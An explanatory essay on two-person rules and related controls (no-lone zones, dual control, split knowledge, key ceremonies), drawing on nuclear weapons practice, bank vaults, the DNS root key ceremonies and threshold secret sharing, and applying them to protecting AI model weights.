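# Two-person rules for physical access to high-value assets, from nuclear weapons to AI model weights

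## What is a two-person rule, and what is it meant to prevent?

Under a two-person rule, at least two authorized people must take part in an act or be present in a place, even where one of them could do the work alone. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, banks to vaults, and a few organizations to the cryptographic keys that parts of the internet depend on. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the common idea as preventing any one person from reaching the asset alone. The practice is older than the launch keys that officers turn together in films. Pedersen found an early form of it in the transport of gold in 1855 and another in the safe-deposit business by 1904.

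Suppose a drive fails in a server in a locked room. A technician could replace it in a few minutes, but a two-person rule forbids going in alone. A colleague goes in too, watches the technician swap the drives, and leaves when the technician does. The job takes up two people's time, but the technician is never alone with the other servers or with the old drive, which may still hold readable data.

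Whether that is worthwhile depends on the data. If the server runs an AI model, the drive may hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and because the original stays in place, the owner may never notice the theft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the most capable models to automate AI research itself, which would give states a strong reason to steal them. Their draft would require two authorized people in the room at all times and an escort for any outside technician.

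### The forms of the rule

Organizations use the term "two-person rule" for several different things, the simplest of which is a requirement that a second person be present. In a no-lone zone, nobody may be alone, whatever their clearance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *no-lone zone (NLZ)* adds that the occupants must remain within sight of each other. Its definition applies only "when staffed", so the room may be empty. An access system can enforce part of this by counting people to check that the room holds either nobody or at least two authorized people, a condition called dual occupancy. But counting doesn't detect whether they can see each other, so two people working behind different rows of racks would pass the check even though each is, in effect, alone.

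Two-person integrity is more demanding because it requires two authorized people to watch each other throughout, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. NIST defines *two-person control* in nearly the same way, as continuous surveillance and control of the material by at least two people who can each recognize incorrect procedures and who know the security requirements. A dishonest technician can still plug in a small device while the colleague reads a message, and the rule doesn't cover someone who logs in to the server from another building.

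Dual control means using a lock, device or procedure that works only when two people each do their part. *Internal Routine and Controls*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (2004) guidance for examiners of American banks, gives the standard example of a vault whose two keys or combinations are held by different employees. Such a lock controls who can open the door but has no effect on what happens afterward. The technician and the colleague could each turn a key, and the colleague could then go back to a desk, leaving the technician alone with every server in the room.

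A dishonest person can also try to get the other key. The gold stolen from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 was in safes with two locks that took different keys. According to Pedersen, the thief got a wax impression of one key from an accomplice inside the company and made an impression of the other himself, after finding it in a railway employee's unlocked cupboard. He then opened the safes on the train with copied keys, and the locks worked as designed.

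Split knowledge divides a secret, such as a combination, so that no one person knows all of it. If two people each memorize three digits of a six-digit combination, each has only 1,000 possibilities left to try instead of 1,000,000, and a patient thief could try them all. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme that avoids this weakness, in which any *m* of *n* holders can recover the secret and fewer cannot. Pedersen gives the example of twenty shares with a threshold of eight, where seven holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret.

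Under split knowledge, one dishonest holder can still withhold a share or copy the secret when the holders assemble it for a legitimate purpose. If every share is necessary, any holder can lock everyone else out by withholding or forgetting one, and a threshold below *n* exists partly to prevent that. People also still know what they learned after they leave. Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), which covers the staff who look after the master signing key of the internet's naming system, therefore requires new lock combinations when someone with access departs.

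Finally, dual authorization requires two people, who need not be in the same room, to approve a command or request. For example, a computer might block an instruction to copy a file until two administrators in different cities have approved it. The control covers only the commands on its list, so it would not stop someone from pulling a drive out of a rack. A dishonest administrator can also describe a harmful change as routine and hope that the approver does not read it closely.

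An organization with valuable data on physical machines might want both a no-lone zone and dual authorization, because a no-lone zone does not prevent remote copying and dual authorization does not stop someone from taking the drive. Thiergart and colleagues list the two separately, with the requirement that two people be present among their physical controls and dual authorization among their controls on access to systems.

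Other documents don't separate these terms as clearly. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* requires both "the presence and actions" of two people. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* applies dual authorization to changes in computer systems and says it "may also be known as two-person control". In the Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access*, the phrase means two people with separate cards, keys or PINs entering a sensitive area. The same framework's *Two-Person Rule* covers changes to technology, so the framework roughly swaps the two labels. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses "joint custody" for the two-key vault and "dual control" for one employee checking another's work. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* states only the goal, that no lone individual has unrestricted access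 to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset, and any of the forms above might serve that goal to some degree.

Because of this confusion, a company could install approval software, report that it has a two-person rule, and still let technicians into the server room alone.

### Three aims that can conflict

The technician's colleague might be there to deter or stop a theft, to catch an honest mistake such as pulling the wrong drive, or just to be able to say afterwards what happened. Having a witness protects honest technicians as well as deterring dishonest ones.

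Banks wanted witnesses to vault access as early as 1904, when a committee of the American Bankers' Association worried about customers who would claim that something had vanished from a safe-deposit box. The committee complained of attendants who handled both keys while the customer was out of sight, and it recommended that two people be present whenever the vault was opened or closed. Pedersen thinks the committee was concerned more with liability than with protecting the assets for their own sake. To win a lawsuit, a bank needs someone who can testify, but that person doesn't have to be able to overpower a thief or know much about vaults.

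Sole access sometimes provides better accountability than shared access. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation advises banks to give each teller a separate cash fund that nobody else can access. If two tellers shared a drawer and money went missing, the bank could not tell which of them was responsible. The second teller would serve as a witness only if the two watched each other all day.

Catching mistakes requires a different arrangement. Pedersen describes a system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators make the same change on separate copies of a computer system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked participants to plant a hidden way in, each chose a different kind and a different place, and the system flagged every one. This was almost certain to happen, because the participants had not agreed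 on what to plant. The test still shows that duplicating work can expose one careless or malicious administrator without anyone watching them work, though the system would not catch two administrators who planned the same sabotage.

In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. Canadian and US regulators soon required two people in the cockpit at all times, so another crew member must step in when one pilot leaves. A cabin attendant can open the door for the returning pilot and may deter a suicidal pilot who has stayed in the cockpit. But the attendant probably cannot tell a wrong control input from a right one, so the rule does little to catch errors.

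European pilots objected that the rule also let people into the cockpit who might have passed less stringent background checks. In a survey by the European regulator, many respondents wrote that the rule created more risk than it removed, and in late 2016 the regulator proposed leaving the decision to airlines. Pedersen reports that 86 percent of those respondents were pilots, the people the rule puts under watch. Their objection about vetting is still fair, because each additional person with access is another possible insider, meaning someone who misuses authorized access.

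A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2009 that a two-person rule in laboratories handling dangerous pathogens could help against insiders, but that it was costly, onerous and physically hazardous for the extra person. The task force thought video monitoring could be better at detection and deterrence. Cameras provide a record without exposing a second person to infection, but whoever is watching the screen may be several locked doors away, too far to physically stop someone.

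### When the rule works, and how it fails

For two-person integrity around the failed drive, five things have to be true.

1. Both people are authorized. The US Air Force, in the instructions that Pedersen summarizes, requires everyone who works on a nuclear weapon to hold a certificate of personal reliability and a designation for the particular task. Public Technical Identifiers likewise treats two-person integrity, dual control and dual occupancy as separate concepts that all depend on careful selection of staff.
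2. Both understand the task. A security guard can confirm that the technician replaced something, but perhaps not that the new part is an ordinary drive. The US Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) require that both people present can detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures, and NIST wants both to have the skill to judge whether a change matches what the organization approved.
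3. Each can see what the other is doing. Standing at the door of a server room is usually not enough.
4. Each can stop the work or raise an alarm. The official definitions dwell on detecting a wrong act and say little about what follows. A junior escort who sees a senior engineer do something odd needs a way to halt the job, and some assurance that using it will not end a career.
5. Neither can obtain the other's half, whether that half is a key, a card, a code or a share of a secret. The cupboard of 1855 failed this test.

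The other forms need only some of these. Two people who approve a command from different cities never see each other, but they still have to understand the command and be unable to log in as each other.

A rule that meets all five conditions can still fail, because the conditions describe what the two people are able to do, not what they will do. A colleague who has watched a hundred drive replacements may be looking elsewhere during the next one and miss a theft. The colleague may also join in, which leaves the organization without a reliable witness, since the two accomplices can vouch for each other. Or someone may coerce the colleague, or both people, by threatening them or their families.

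The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation writes that if the two employees who hold a vault's keys or combinations guard them carefully, "only collusion can bypass the important control feature". That is nearly right, but it overlooks coercion. Two honest, careful employees may still open the vault if someone is holding a relative at gunpoint.

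## How do two-person rules guard nuclear weapons?

The US armed forces use several forms of the two-person rule to guard nuclear weapons. Two qualified people watch each other whenever anyone works on a weapon, and locks and codes divide control over its use. The locks came out of a debate around 1960 about American weapons in Europe, where a single soldier was sometimes the only guard between an allied pilot and a nuclear bomb.

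### From a single sentry to coded locks

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), by Fred Iklé at the research organization RAND, proposed locks on the weapons themselves. It also called for more sensors that would keep a warhead from firing unless they detected that someone had authorized its use.

Two years later Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured bases in Europe with members of Congress. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts his memory of one stop, where a young American soldier was guarding German fighter-bombers that stood ready with American nuclear weapons on board. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the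 bombs.

Agnew told this story many years later, so some details may be wrong, but the legislators came home with the same worry. They doubted that the United States really had custody of the weapons, and they wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit. They also recommended electronic locking devices. According to their committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its consultants Agnew and John Foster had been studying such devices since 1960.

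A second sentry would have helped only a little on that German airfield. Two sentries can watch each other, and one can call for help, but they may not be able to stop several pilots determined to leave. A lock on the bomb works whether or not the sentries stop the pilots.

On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) shows that the decision covered American units' weapons as well as those meant for allies. These devices, now called permissive action links, are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The Joint Committee supported the decision but worried about fitting the devices to every weapon system before anyone had experience operating them.

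Pedersen reproduces the four aims that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out for the devices. The devices should guard against a single psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat, and make the weapons useless to any group or foreign power that seized them. A two-person rule mainly serves the first aim, because a rebellious unit or a foreign army can easily supply a second person.

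The requirement that two people be present around a weapon is harder to date. Pedersen could not trace it to one procedure. A 1979 report for a Navy weapons center lists a two-man rule for access to nuclear material. Pedersen notes that the later Air Force instructions, which go back to at least 1993, also require each person to be able to detect a wrong act, which the Navy report did not. If the wording reflects the practice, the second person was by then expected to understand the work as well as be present.

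### Who may join a team

The current rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. Both must be able to detect incorrect procedures and be familiar with the safety and security requirements. The wording is almost the same as in the department's 1996 version, but the rule now also covers certain components that the military services designate.

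The department also tells the services to use only as many people as the operation needs, which limits the number of possible insiders. Specific safety rules can allow exceptions to the two-person rule, such as for the pilot of a single-seat aircraft.

In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the service sets out who qualifies for what it calls a two-person concept team. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control taken together.) A commander authorizes each member, and a supervisor verifies that the person:

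- holds certification under the Personnel Reliability Program;
- knows the surety requirements of the task;
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure;
- has completed nuclear surety training;
- has a designation to perform the task.

The training includes a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 percent, and everyone repeats the training every 15 months. The Air Force makes the qualification specific to the task, presumably because a general test can't show that someone would notice a mistake in a particular job. A technician who knows bombs well may miss an error in work on a missile's guidance set.

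The rules forbid some pairings even if both people have a good reason to be there. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The person who controls entry to a no-lone zone may not form a team with somebody inside it. A specialist who doesn't qualify may enter for a specific task only if a full two-person team escorts them, which makes at least three people. At allied bases, foreign nationals may serve on a team if their own country runs an equivalent reliability program.

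The Air Force clearly marks no-lone zones at the entry points inside a facility, with signs that remind authorized technicians not to go farther alone. It forbids signs on the outside, which would show strangers where to look.

### One maintenance task, from entry to closing

Suppose two technicians have to replace a part on a bomb in storage. The detailed checklists are not public, but the published rules determine much of what happens.

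Before the technicians go in, their supervisor verifies that both qualify for this job. They then receive a briefing on the planned work, the boundaries of the no-lone zone and the location of the weapons inside it. The briefing also covers radiation, emergencies and the two-person rule. At the entrance, the entry controller admits only authorized people. If one technician is late, the other has to wait outside, because the controller can't serve as the second person.

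Once inside, the technicians must be sure what they are working on. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires each unit to have a reliable way to tell nuclear weapons from the dummies built to resemble them. Crews at Minot Air Force Base failed to make this distinction in 2007 and loaded live warheads onto a bomber. The unit must also verify that the weapon is in a safe condition.

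The technicians may use only equipment, procedures and checklists that match the approved publications, so they can't improvise if the part is stuck. The Air Force's safety center has to approve any new maintenance procedure in advance, including one that would bypass a safety feature. This helps the second person, who can spot a departure from a written step much more easily than they can judge whether an improvisation is harmless.

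One technician removes a cover while the other follows along. If the first reaches for the wrong connector, the second must act immediately to stop the mistake and then report it to the supervisor. Because the U.S. Air Force requires this, an airman who stops a superior can point to the rule, though stepping in may still take courage.

Some covers, switches and handles carry a wire with a numbered or stamped seal, so that anyone who opens them leaves evidence. After removing a stamped seal, the technicians destroy its markings so that nobody can reuse it. When they finish, they install a new seal together and check it immediately. Other people store and account for the seals, because a technician who kept a spare could come back later, open the cover and hide the visit with a fresh seal. If the technicians find a seal that somebody else has broken, the unit keeps the system under control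 while the safety manager investigates, and reseals it only after confirming that nothing is wrong with the weapon.

The two must keep watch until an authorized team relieves them or they have secured the weapon. A team of only two has a problem when one person needs the lavatory, because the other would be left alone with the weapon. If there are three, one may go out of sight into a lavatory or similar compartment from which nobody could reach the weapon, provided the other two know where the third is and why.

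At the end, the technicians fully reassemble the bomb, leave, and lock the facility. They must watch each other until the weapon is secure.

### What counts as a violation

Under Air Force rules, a violation occurs if one person in a no-lone zone has the chance to tamper with or damage a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if the person touches nothing. Critical components are parts that the Air Force has designated for special control, such as some code-handling devices. Anyone who detects a violation must report it.

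A brief lapse doesn't count as a violation if nobody had a chance to do harm. Team members may also lose sight of each other briefly when constant observation would be unsafe or impossible. This allowance is more forgiving than NIST's line-of-sight requirement, and it seems sensible for work on large missiles and aircraft. But it leaves the team to judge whether someone who was behind a fuselage for half a minute could have done harm.

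People may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens someone's safety or the weapon's security. War exercises don't qualify. Exempting them would have created regular, predictable times when a lone person could get at a weapon.

If a unit has failed to store or protect a critical component properly, the Air Force must withdraw the component's certification for use unless investigators can positively rule out tampering. A technician who goes in alone to fetch a forgotten wrench might therefore put an expensive part out of service, so colleagues and supervisors have a practical reason to care about the rule even when they trust the technician.

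### Screening the people, and people who know too much

A second person is only useful if that person is reliable. The military tries to ensure this through the Personnel Reliability Program, which recent manuals call the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. The Department of Defense applies it to people who handle nuclear weapons, have access to them, or control access to them, such as guards. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* describes its purpose as weeding out unstable or unreliable people.

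According to Pedersen, the parallel program for chemical weapons requires emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training. An older Marine Corps study described the program's requirements as identical to the nuclear ones. The department requires continual evaluation of people in nuclear operations. Someone who was steady when hired may later run into debt, start drinking or develop a grievance.

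Pairing depends on this program because a two-person rule doesn't itself screen out unreliable partners. If screening were careless, the watcher might be as dangerous as the person being watched, or too unwell to pay attention. Screening will also miss some people, and a reliable partner may then notice what the screeners didn't. The ban on pairing two people with interim certification fits this reasoning, because it means the unit has fully assessed the reliability of at least one partner.

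The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also bars anyone with Sigma 14 access, because of what they know, from two-person teams that could get at a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for information about how someone could deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon without authority, including ways around its safeguards. The services must track who has had this access and limit their assignments accordingly.

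The likely reason is that a person who knows about a hidden weakness could exploit it with a movement that looks like normal maintenance to a partner who doesn't know about it. Teaching the partner about the weakness wouldn't help, because then two people would have both the knowledge and the access instead of one.

So the department gives the knowledge and the access to different people, much as split knowledge gives them different halves of a combination. The drawback is that the experts best able to spot a subtle attempt to bypass the safeguards can't be the ones standing next to the weapon. The department seems to have decided that an expert insider is the greater danger, which is plausible given how much damage one successful attempt would do.

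### Locks, launch keys and codes

Locks and sensors can do some of the guarding when nobody is there to watch. The U.S. Air Force requires a vault that stores a critical component to have either two padlocks that no individual can open alone or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors send signals to a distant room that is always staffed.

The arrangements for maintenance at a Minuteman missile launch center show how people, locks and seals can substitute for one another. Once a team has removed all critical components, one qualified person may monitor a particular door alone, provided that two combination locks secure it. There are two ways to divide the combinations:

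- The monitor knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. Because the monitor can already open half of the door's protection, the team adds a numbered seal. It confirms the number with a unit elsewhere both when it closes the seal and when it breaks it.
- The monitor knows neither combination, and different members of the maintenance team know one each. In this case the Air Force doesn't require the seal.

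A tamper-evident seal can protect some stored components without a second person, but the Air Force won't accept a seal in place of two-person control if a code that nobody can overwrite has passed through the device. A broken seal shows that someone got in, which helps if the unit can then test the device or change the code, but is too late if the intruder has copied a code that can't be changed. Model weights have the same problem, because their owner can't make a stolen copy useless by issuing new weights.

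Launch controls also use distance. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on the Titan II missile, which would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time. The switches were too far apart for one person to operate both. This dual control forces two people to act together, but it doesn't verify that they have a valid order.

As of 1987, American submarines relied on their crews rather than on coded locks, called permissive action links, to prevent an unauthorized launch, according to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites. The whole crew heard an announcement that a launch order had arrived, and two teams of officers verified the order. Crew members who had no part in the launch sequence held the keys and handed them over only after the order was verified. An unauthorized launch would have required many people to cooperate or be deceived.

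Permissive action links offer more protection than a second key because the code can be withheld from the people beside the weapon. Early versions put two combination locks on one weapon, much like the bank vaults in the last section. The military later replaced these with electromechanical locks, which a two-person team operated by connecting a portable box.

Resetting the code also took two people. Pedersen cites a 1973 Sandia report on a five-digit lock for which one person set the first two digits and another set the last two, while both could see the middle digit. Each person would have to try at most 100 combinations to find the other's two digits, so having a second person in the room still makes the lock more secure.

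Today's codes may be used only as the proper authority directs. The Department of Defense describes permissive action links as devices that delay unauthorized acts, so someone with enough time and skill might get past one. But a code held elsewhere still protects against two corrupt technicians better than adding a third technician would.

This holds only if the code is secret. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, as saying that Strategic Air Command set the missiles' locks to all zeros. The crews' launch checklist included a step to confirm that nobody had dialed in another digit. By Blair's account, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with an authorized one. He told Burr that Minuteman missiles had no real locking codes until 1977.

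Blair also told Burr that two Minuteman crew members together could have composed a complete and valid launch order to transmit to the entire missile force. If he is right, the two-person rule was for years the main obstacle to an unauthorized order from a launch crew.

### Civil nuclear sites

Civil nuclear plants also face insider threats, and they have fewer soldiers and less rigid routines. Pedersen summarizes the International Atomic Energy Agency's published advice on escorts and the two-person rule. Escorts should know where the people they accompany may go and what those people must not do. Team members should rotate to reduce complacency, and more than one person should take part when tools and equipment change hands. Someone could easily smuggle something in or out in a tool bag, and a partner watching the work may pay no attention to the bag.

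Two-person rules can also guard against sabotage. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian power reactor, which took only a short time alone with a valve. The turbine overheated, and the reactor stayed shut until December. Investigators suspected someone with authorized access, and the plant afterwards introduced a two-person requirement in sensitive areas. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so a no-lone zone drawn only around the reactor and its fuel would not have protected it.

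## How do key ceremonies keep a cryptographic key out of any one person's hands?

A cryptographic key is a long number that, like model weights, a thief can copy without removing the original. A two-person team therefore can't rule out theft by checking that the key is still there, as it could with a bomb. To prevent copying, organizations keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. They activate these devices only at a scripted meeting called a key ceremony. The ceremonies for the master key of the internet's naming system are unusually well documented, because the operator publishes its policies, scripts and video recordings.

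### What the root key does

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. Someone who can insert a false answer can send users to a fake site. A set of extensions called DNSSEC counters this by adding digital signatures that let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check the answers. The signatures form a chain. Those in the root zone, which lists all the top-level domains, authenticate the keys of .org, and those in .org authenticate the keys of example.org.

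Two kinds of key sign the root zone. Verisign holds the zone signing key, which signs the data itself. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the key signing key, which signs only the short list of keys that resolvers should accept for the root. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that this split lets ICANN's key make few signatures and stay the same for years, while Verisign changes its own key every 90 days. Resolvers worldwide store the public half of ICANN's key, and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) notes that every resolver that checks signatures needs an update when that key changes.

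A thief with the private half of the key could sign a false list of keys and then forge answers for any domain name. Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate, operates the key. Its president, Davies (2020), explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design guards above all against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it learns of a theft.

### From notice of entry to the safe room

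ICANN keeps the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and usually holds four ceremonies a year. Before each one, Verisign sends a request that lists the keys it will use in the next quarter. ICANN's staff compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and confirm it with Verisign by telephone or some other separate channel. They also write a script that covers every step. These preparations follow IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). (IANA is the name under which Public Technical Identifiers does this work.)

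Anyone entering must first notify the manager who controls physical access. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025), the monitoring company must treat any entry the manager hasn't approved in advance as an intrusion, even if everyone inside has a valid badge. The building's guards must then remove whoever is there or call the police. Two corrupt employees with the right badges would therefore also need a plausible reason for their visit.

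Each site has seven nested tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 lead from the outside world to the ceremony room, which is tier 4. Tier 5 is the safe room, a cage reachable only through the ceremony room. Tier 6 consists of two safes, and tier 7 consists of the HSMs in one safe and the safe deposit boxes in the other.

The policy of October 2025 gives four staff roles the following access:

| Role | Tier 3 | Tier 4: ceremony room | Tier 5: safe room | Tier 6: opening a safe |
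|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator, who runs the meeting | Alone | With an Internal Witness | With an Internal Witness | No |
| System Administrator, who looks after the equipment | Alone | With an Internal Witness | With both a Ceremony Administrator and an Internal Witness | No |
| Internal Witness, who attests that everyone followed the script | Alone | With a Ceremony Administrator or System Administrator | With a Ceremony Administrator | No |
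| Safe Security Controller, who knows one safe's combination | With escort | With escort | With escort | With escort |

A Ceremony Administrator can enter the ceremony room only with an Internal Witness, so two Administrators aren't enough. This is stricter than dual occupancy, which any two authorized people would satisfy. The people who can open the safes are also different from those who can enter the safe room.

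The person who programs the doors could secretly create a badge that opens all of them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) lets only the System Administrator have the programming codes. The control system is in the safe room, where the System Administrator needs two escorts who must not know the codes. After each ceremony, the access manager compares the list of users in the system with a separate list of people who should have access. Ordinary metal keys can open the doors in an emergency, but using one always sets off an alarm.

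### Opening the safes, signing and resealing

A signing ceremony requires at least nine people. Six are staff: a Ceremony Administrator, a System Administrator, two Internal Witnesses and a Safe Security Controller for each safe. The other three are Crypto Officers, volunteers from outside the organization who each hold the key to one safe deposit box. The second witness is presumably there so that two people can stay in the ceremony room while others are in the cage.

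The Ceremony Administrator and a witness escort one controller into the safe room to open the safe with the deposit boxes. The Ceremony Administrator has a guard key that works on every box, each Crypto Officer has a key to just one, and a box opens only with both keys. Each box holds a tamper-evident bag with the officer's credential for the HSM, such as a smartcard. The second controller opens the safe that holds the HSMs, and nobody may serve as controller for both safes.

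In the ceremony room, the group inserts the credentials of three Crypto Officers into the HSM, one at a time. The device may require a PIN. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes that PIN, 11223344, which is the same for every smartcard. This resembles the zeros that Strategic Air Command reportedly set on its missile locks, but those locks were supposed to depend on a secret code, whereas ICANN relies on the officer having the card and being in the room. A secret PIN would give some protection against a stolen card, but an officer who forgot it could not help activate the HSM. Enough officers to meet the threshold must stay for as long as the HSM is active.

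The Ceremony Administrator then loads Verisign's request from a portable drive. Participants can check the request by having a Verisign representative they know read its hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the software can verify a link to the previous quarter's request. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap.

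Once the signatures are exported and the HSM is deactivated, Verisign can publish the root zone for three months without ICANN's key. The key therefore spends nearly all year in a safe, and it is practical to fly people in whenever it is needed, which would be impossible if it had to sign something every minute.

Before anyone may leave, the group puts all the equipment and credentials into signed, sealed, serial-numbered bags and returns them to the safes. Davies adds that outside witnesses watch every step, that ICANN streams the event, and that participants can interrupt if something worries them. If a step goes wrong, the Ceremony Administrator consults the witness, decides what to do and records the exception.

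### Why outsiders hold the credentials

Each site has seven Crypto Officers, and any three can activate its HSMs. IANA requires the officers to come from separate organizations with no affiliation to Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN or Verisign. A manager at ICANN might be able to pressure three subordinates into a secret signing, but would have much less power over three volunteers in different countries. Outsiders also give the public a reason to believe the ceremony was conducted honestly. Davies argues that DNSSEC is useful only if the internet community is confident that nobody has compromised the key.

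The officers still have to pass a background check at least every five years, under the personnel policy of Public Technical Identifiers. But they have no contractual duty to attend, according to the 2022 procedure, so ICANN needs more officers than any one ceremony requires.

The officers are a weaker barrier than the phrase "3 of 7" suggests. A Ceremony Administrator, an Internal Witness and the two Safe Security Controllers are all staff, and together they can reach both the HSMs and the boxes. They lack the officers' keys, but they could drill the boxes open, and the PIN is public. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to drill the boxes open, on film, if the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire. Four dishonest employees could do the same without filming it, but they would leave drilled locks and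 torn bags behind and would have to explain the visit to the access manager. The outside officers therefore make secret misuse much harder, which fits the aim Davies describes, but they can't physically prevent misuse by a large enough group of staff.

Another seven outsiders, the Recovery Key Share Holders, serve both sites and protect against the loss of the HSMs. Each keeps a share on a smartcard in a bank safe deposit box or somewhere similar, and must prove once a year that they still have it. Any five shares reconstruct a key that decrypts the backups of the signing key. The backups stay in the safes at the two sites, so five holders who met secretly could not recover the signing key without also getting a backup from a safe. When staff carry new keys between the sites, the policy also requires temporary shares to be divided among several couriers.

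The higher threshold makes sense for recovery because recovery should almost never happen. Ceremonies take place every few months, and requiring five officers to travel to each one instead of three would mean more cancellations.

### How a share can reveal nothing

An HSM can count smartcards, but dividing a secret among people requires a mathematical method. Shamir's scheme encodes the secret in a curve and gives each person one point on it. For a threshold of two, the curve can be straight, because it takes two points to determine a line.

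Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The calculation uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps around after 10, as a clock does after 12, so that 13 becomes 2. The person or device that creates the shares picks a random slope, say 4, and calculates 5 + 4*x* for each holder:

- Holder 1 gets 5 + 4 = 9.
- Holder 2 gets 5 + 8 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Holder 3 gets 5 + 12 = 17, which becomes 6.

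If holders 1 and 3 meet, they know the line went from 9 to 6 in two steps. The difference is −3, which is the same as 8 on this clock, so each step is 4. Going back one step from holder 1's share gives 9 − 4 = 5, the secret.

On their own, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 9. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 9, or 1 with a slope of 8, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Each is equally likely because the slope was random, so holder 1 has learned nothing about the secret, unlike someone who holds half of a safe combination. If the arithmetic didn't wrap around and the slope were positive, holder 1 would know that the secret was less than 9.

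For a threshold of three, the method uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of *m* needs a polynomial with *m* − 1 random coefficients. Real systems use far larger numbers.

To keep anyone from copying the complete recovery key, IANA generates it in a hardware security module (HSM) that exports it only as shares. For the same reason, IANA forbids any person or organization from holding the complete key while it protects signing keys that are in use.

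### Choosing how many holders to have

Adding holders makes it less likely that a few absences will lock everyone out, but it also gives a thief more people to approach. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of losing their share or being unavailable when needed, and a separate 1 percent chance that a thief obtains the share. Suppose also that what happens to one holder does not affect the others.

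With 2 of 2, both people must be available, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the owner fails to get in 19 percent of the time. With 2 of 3, lockout requires at least two absences. The probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 for exactly two, plus 0.1³ for all three, or 2.8 percent in total. The same method gives the other figures:

| Arrangement | Chance that the owner is locked out | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
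|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.018% | About 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | About 1 in 480 million |

Going from 2 of 2 to 2 of 3 makes lockout much less likely but roughly triples the risk of theft, because a thief could then target any of three pairs of people. On these assumptions, 3 of 7 has a lower risk of both lockout and theft than either.

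That advantage depends on the holders being fairly trustworthy. If each holder has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, a thief gets enough shares 0.38 percent of the time when any 3 of 7 are required, but only 0.25 percent of the time when both of 2 are required. The two schemes are about equally safe when the chance is 3 percent. Adding unreliable holders can therefore make a secret less safe, even if the threshold also rises.

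The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional society for cryptographers, held its 2025 election using an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted until trustees decrypt the result together. The association required all three trustees to take part, so when one irretrievably lost his part of the key, nobody could learn the result and the association had to run the election again. For future elections, it switched to requiring any two of the three trustees.

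The original rule required all three trustees' shares so that no two trustees could secretly decrypt individual votes. But if each trustee had a 10 percent chance of losing a share, the election would fail 27 percent of the time. Losing the result was mostly an embarrassment because the association could easily repeat the vote, but losing the only key to irreplaceable data would be much worse.

### The jammed safe and the pandemic

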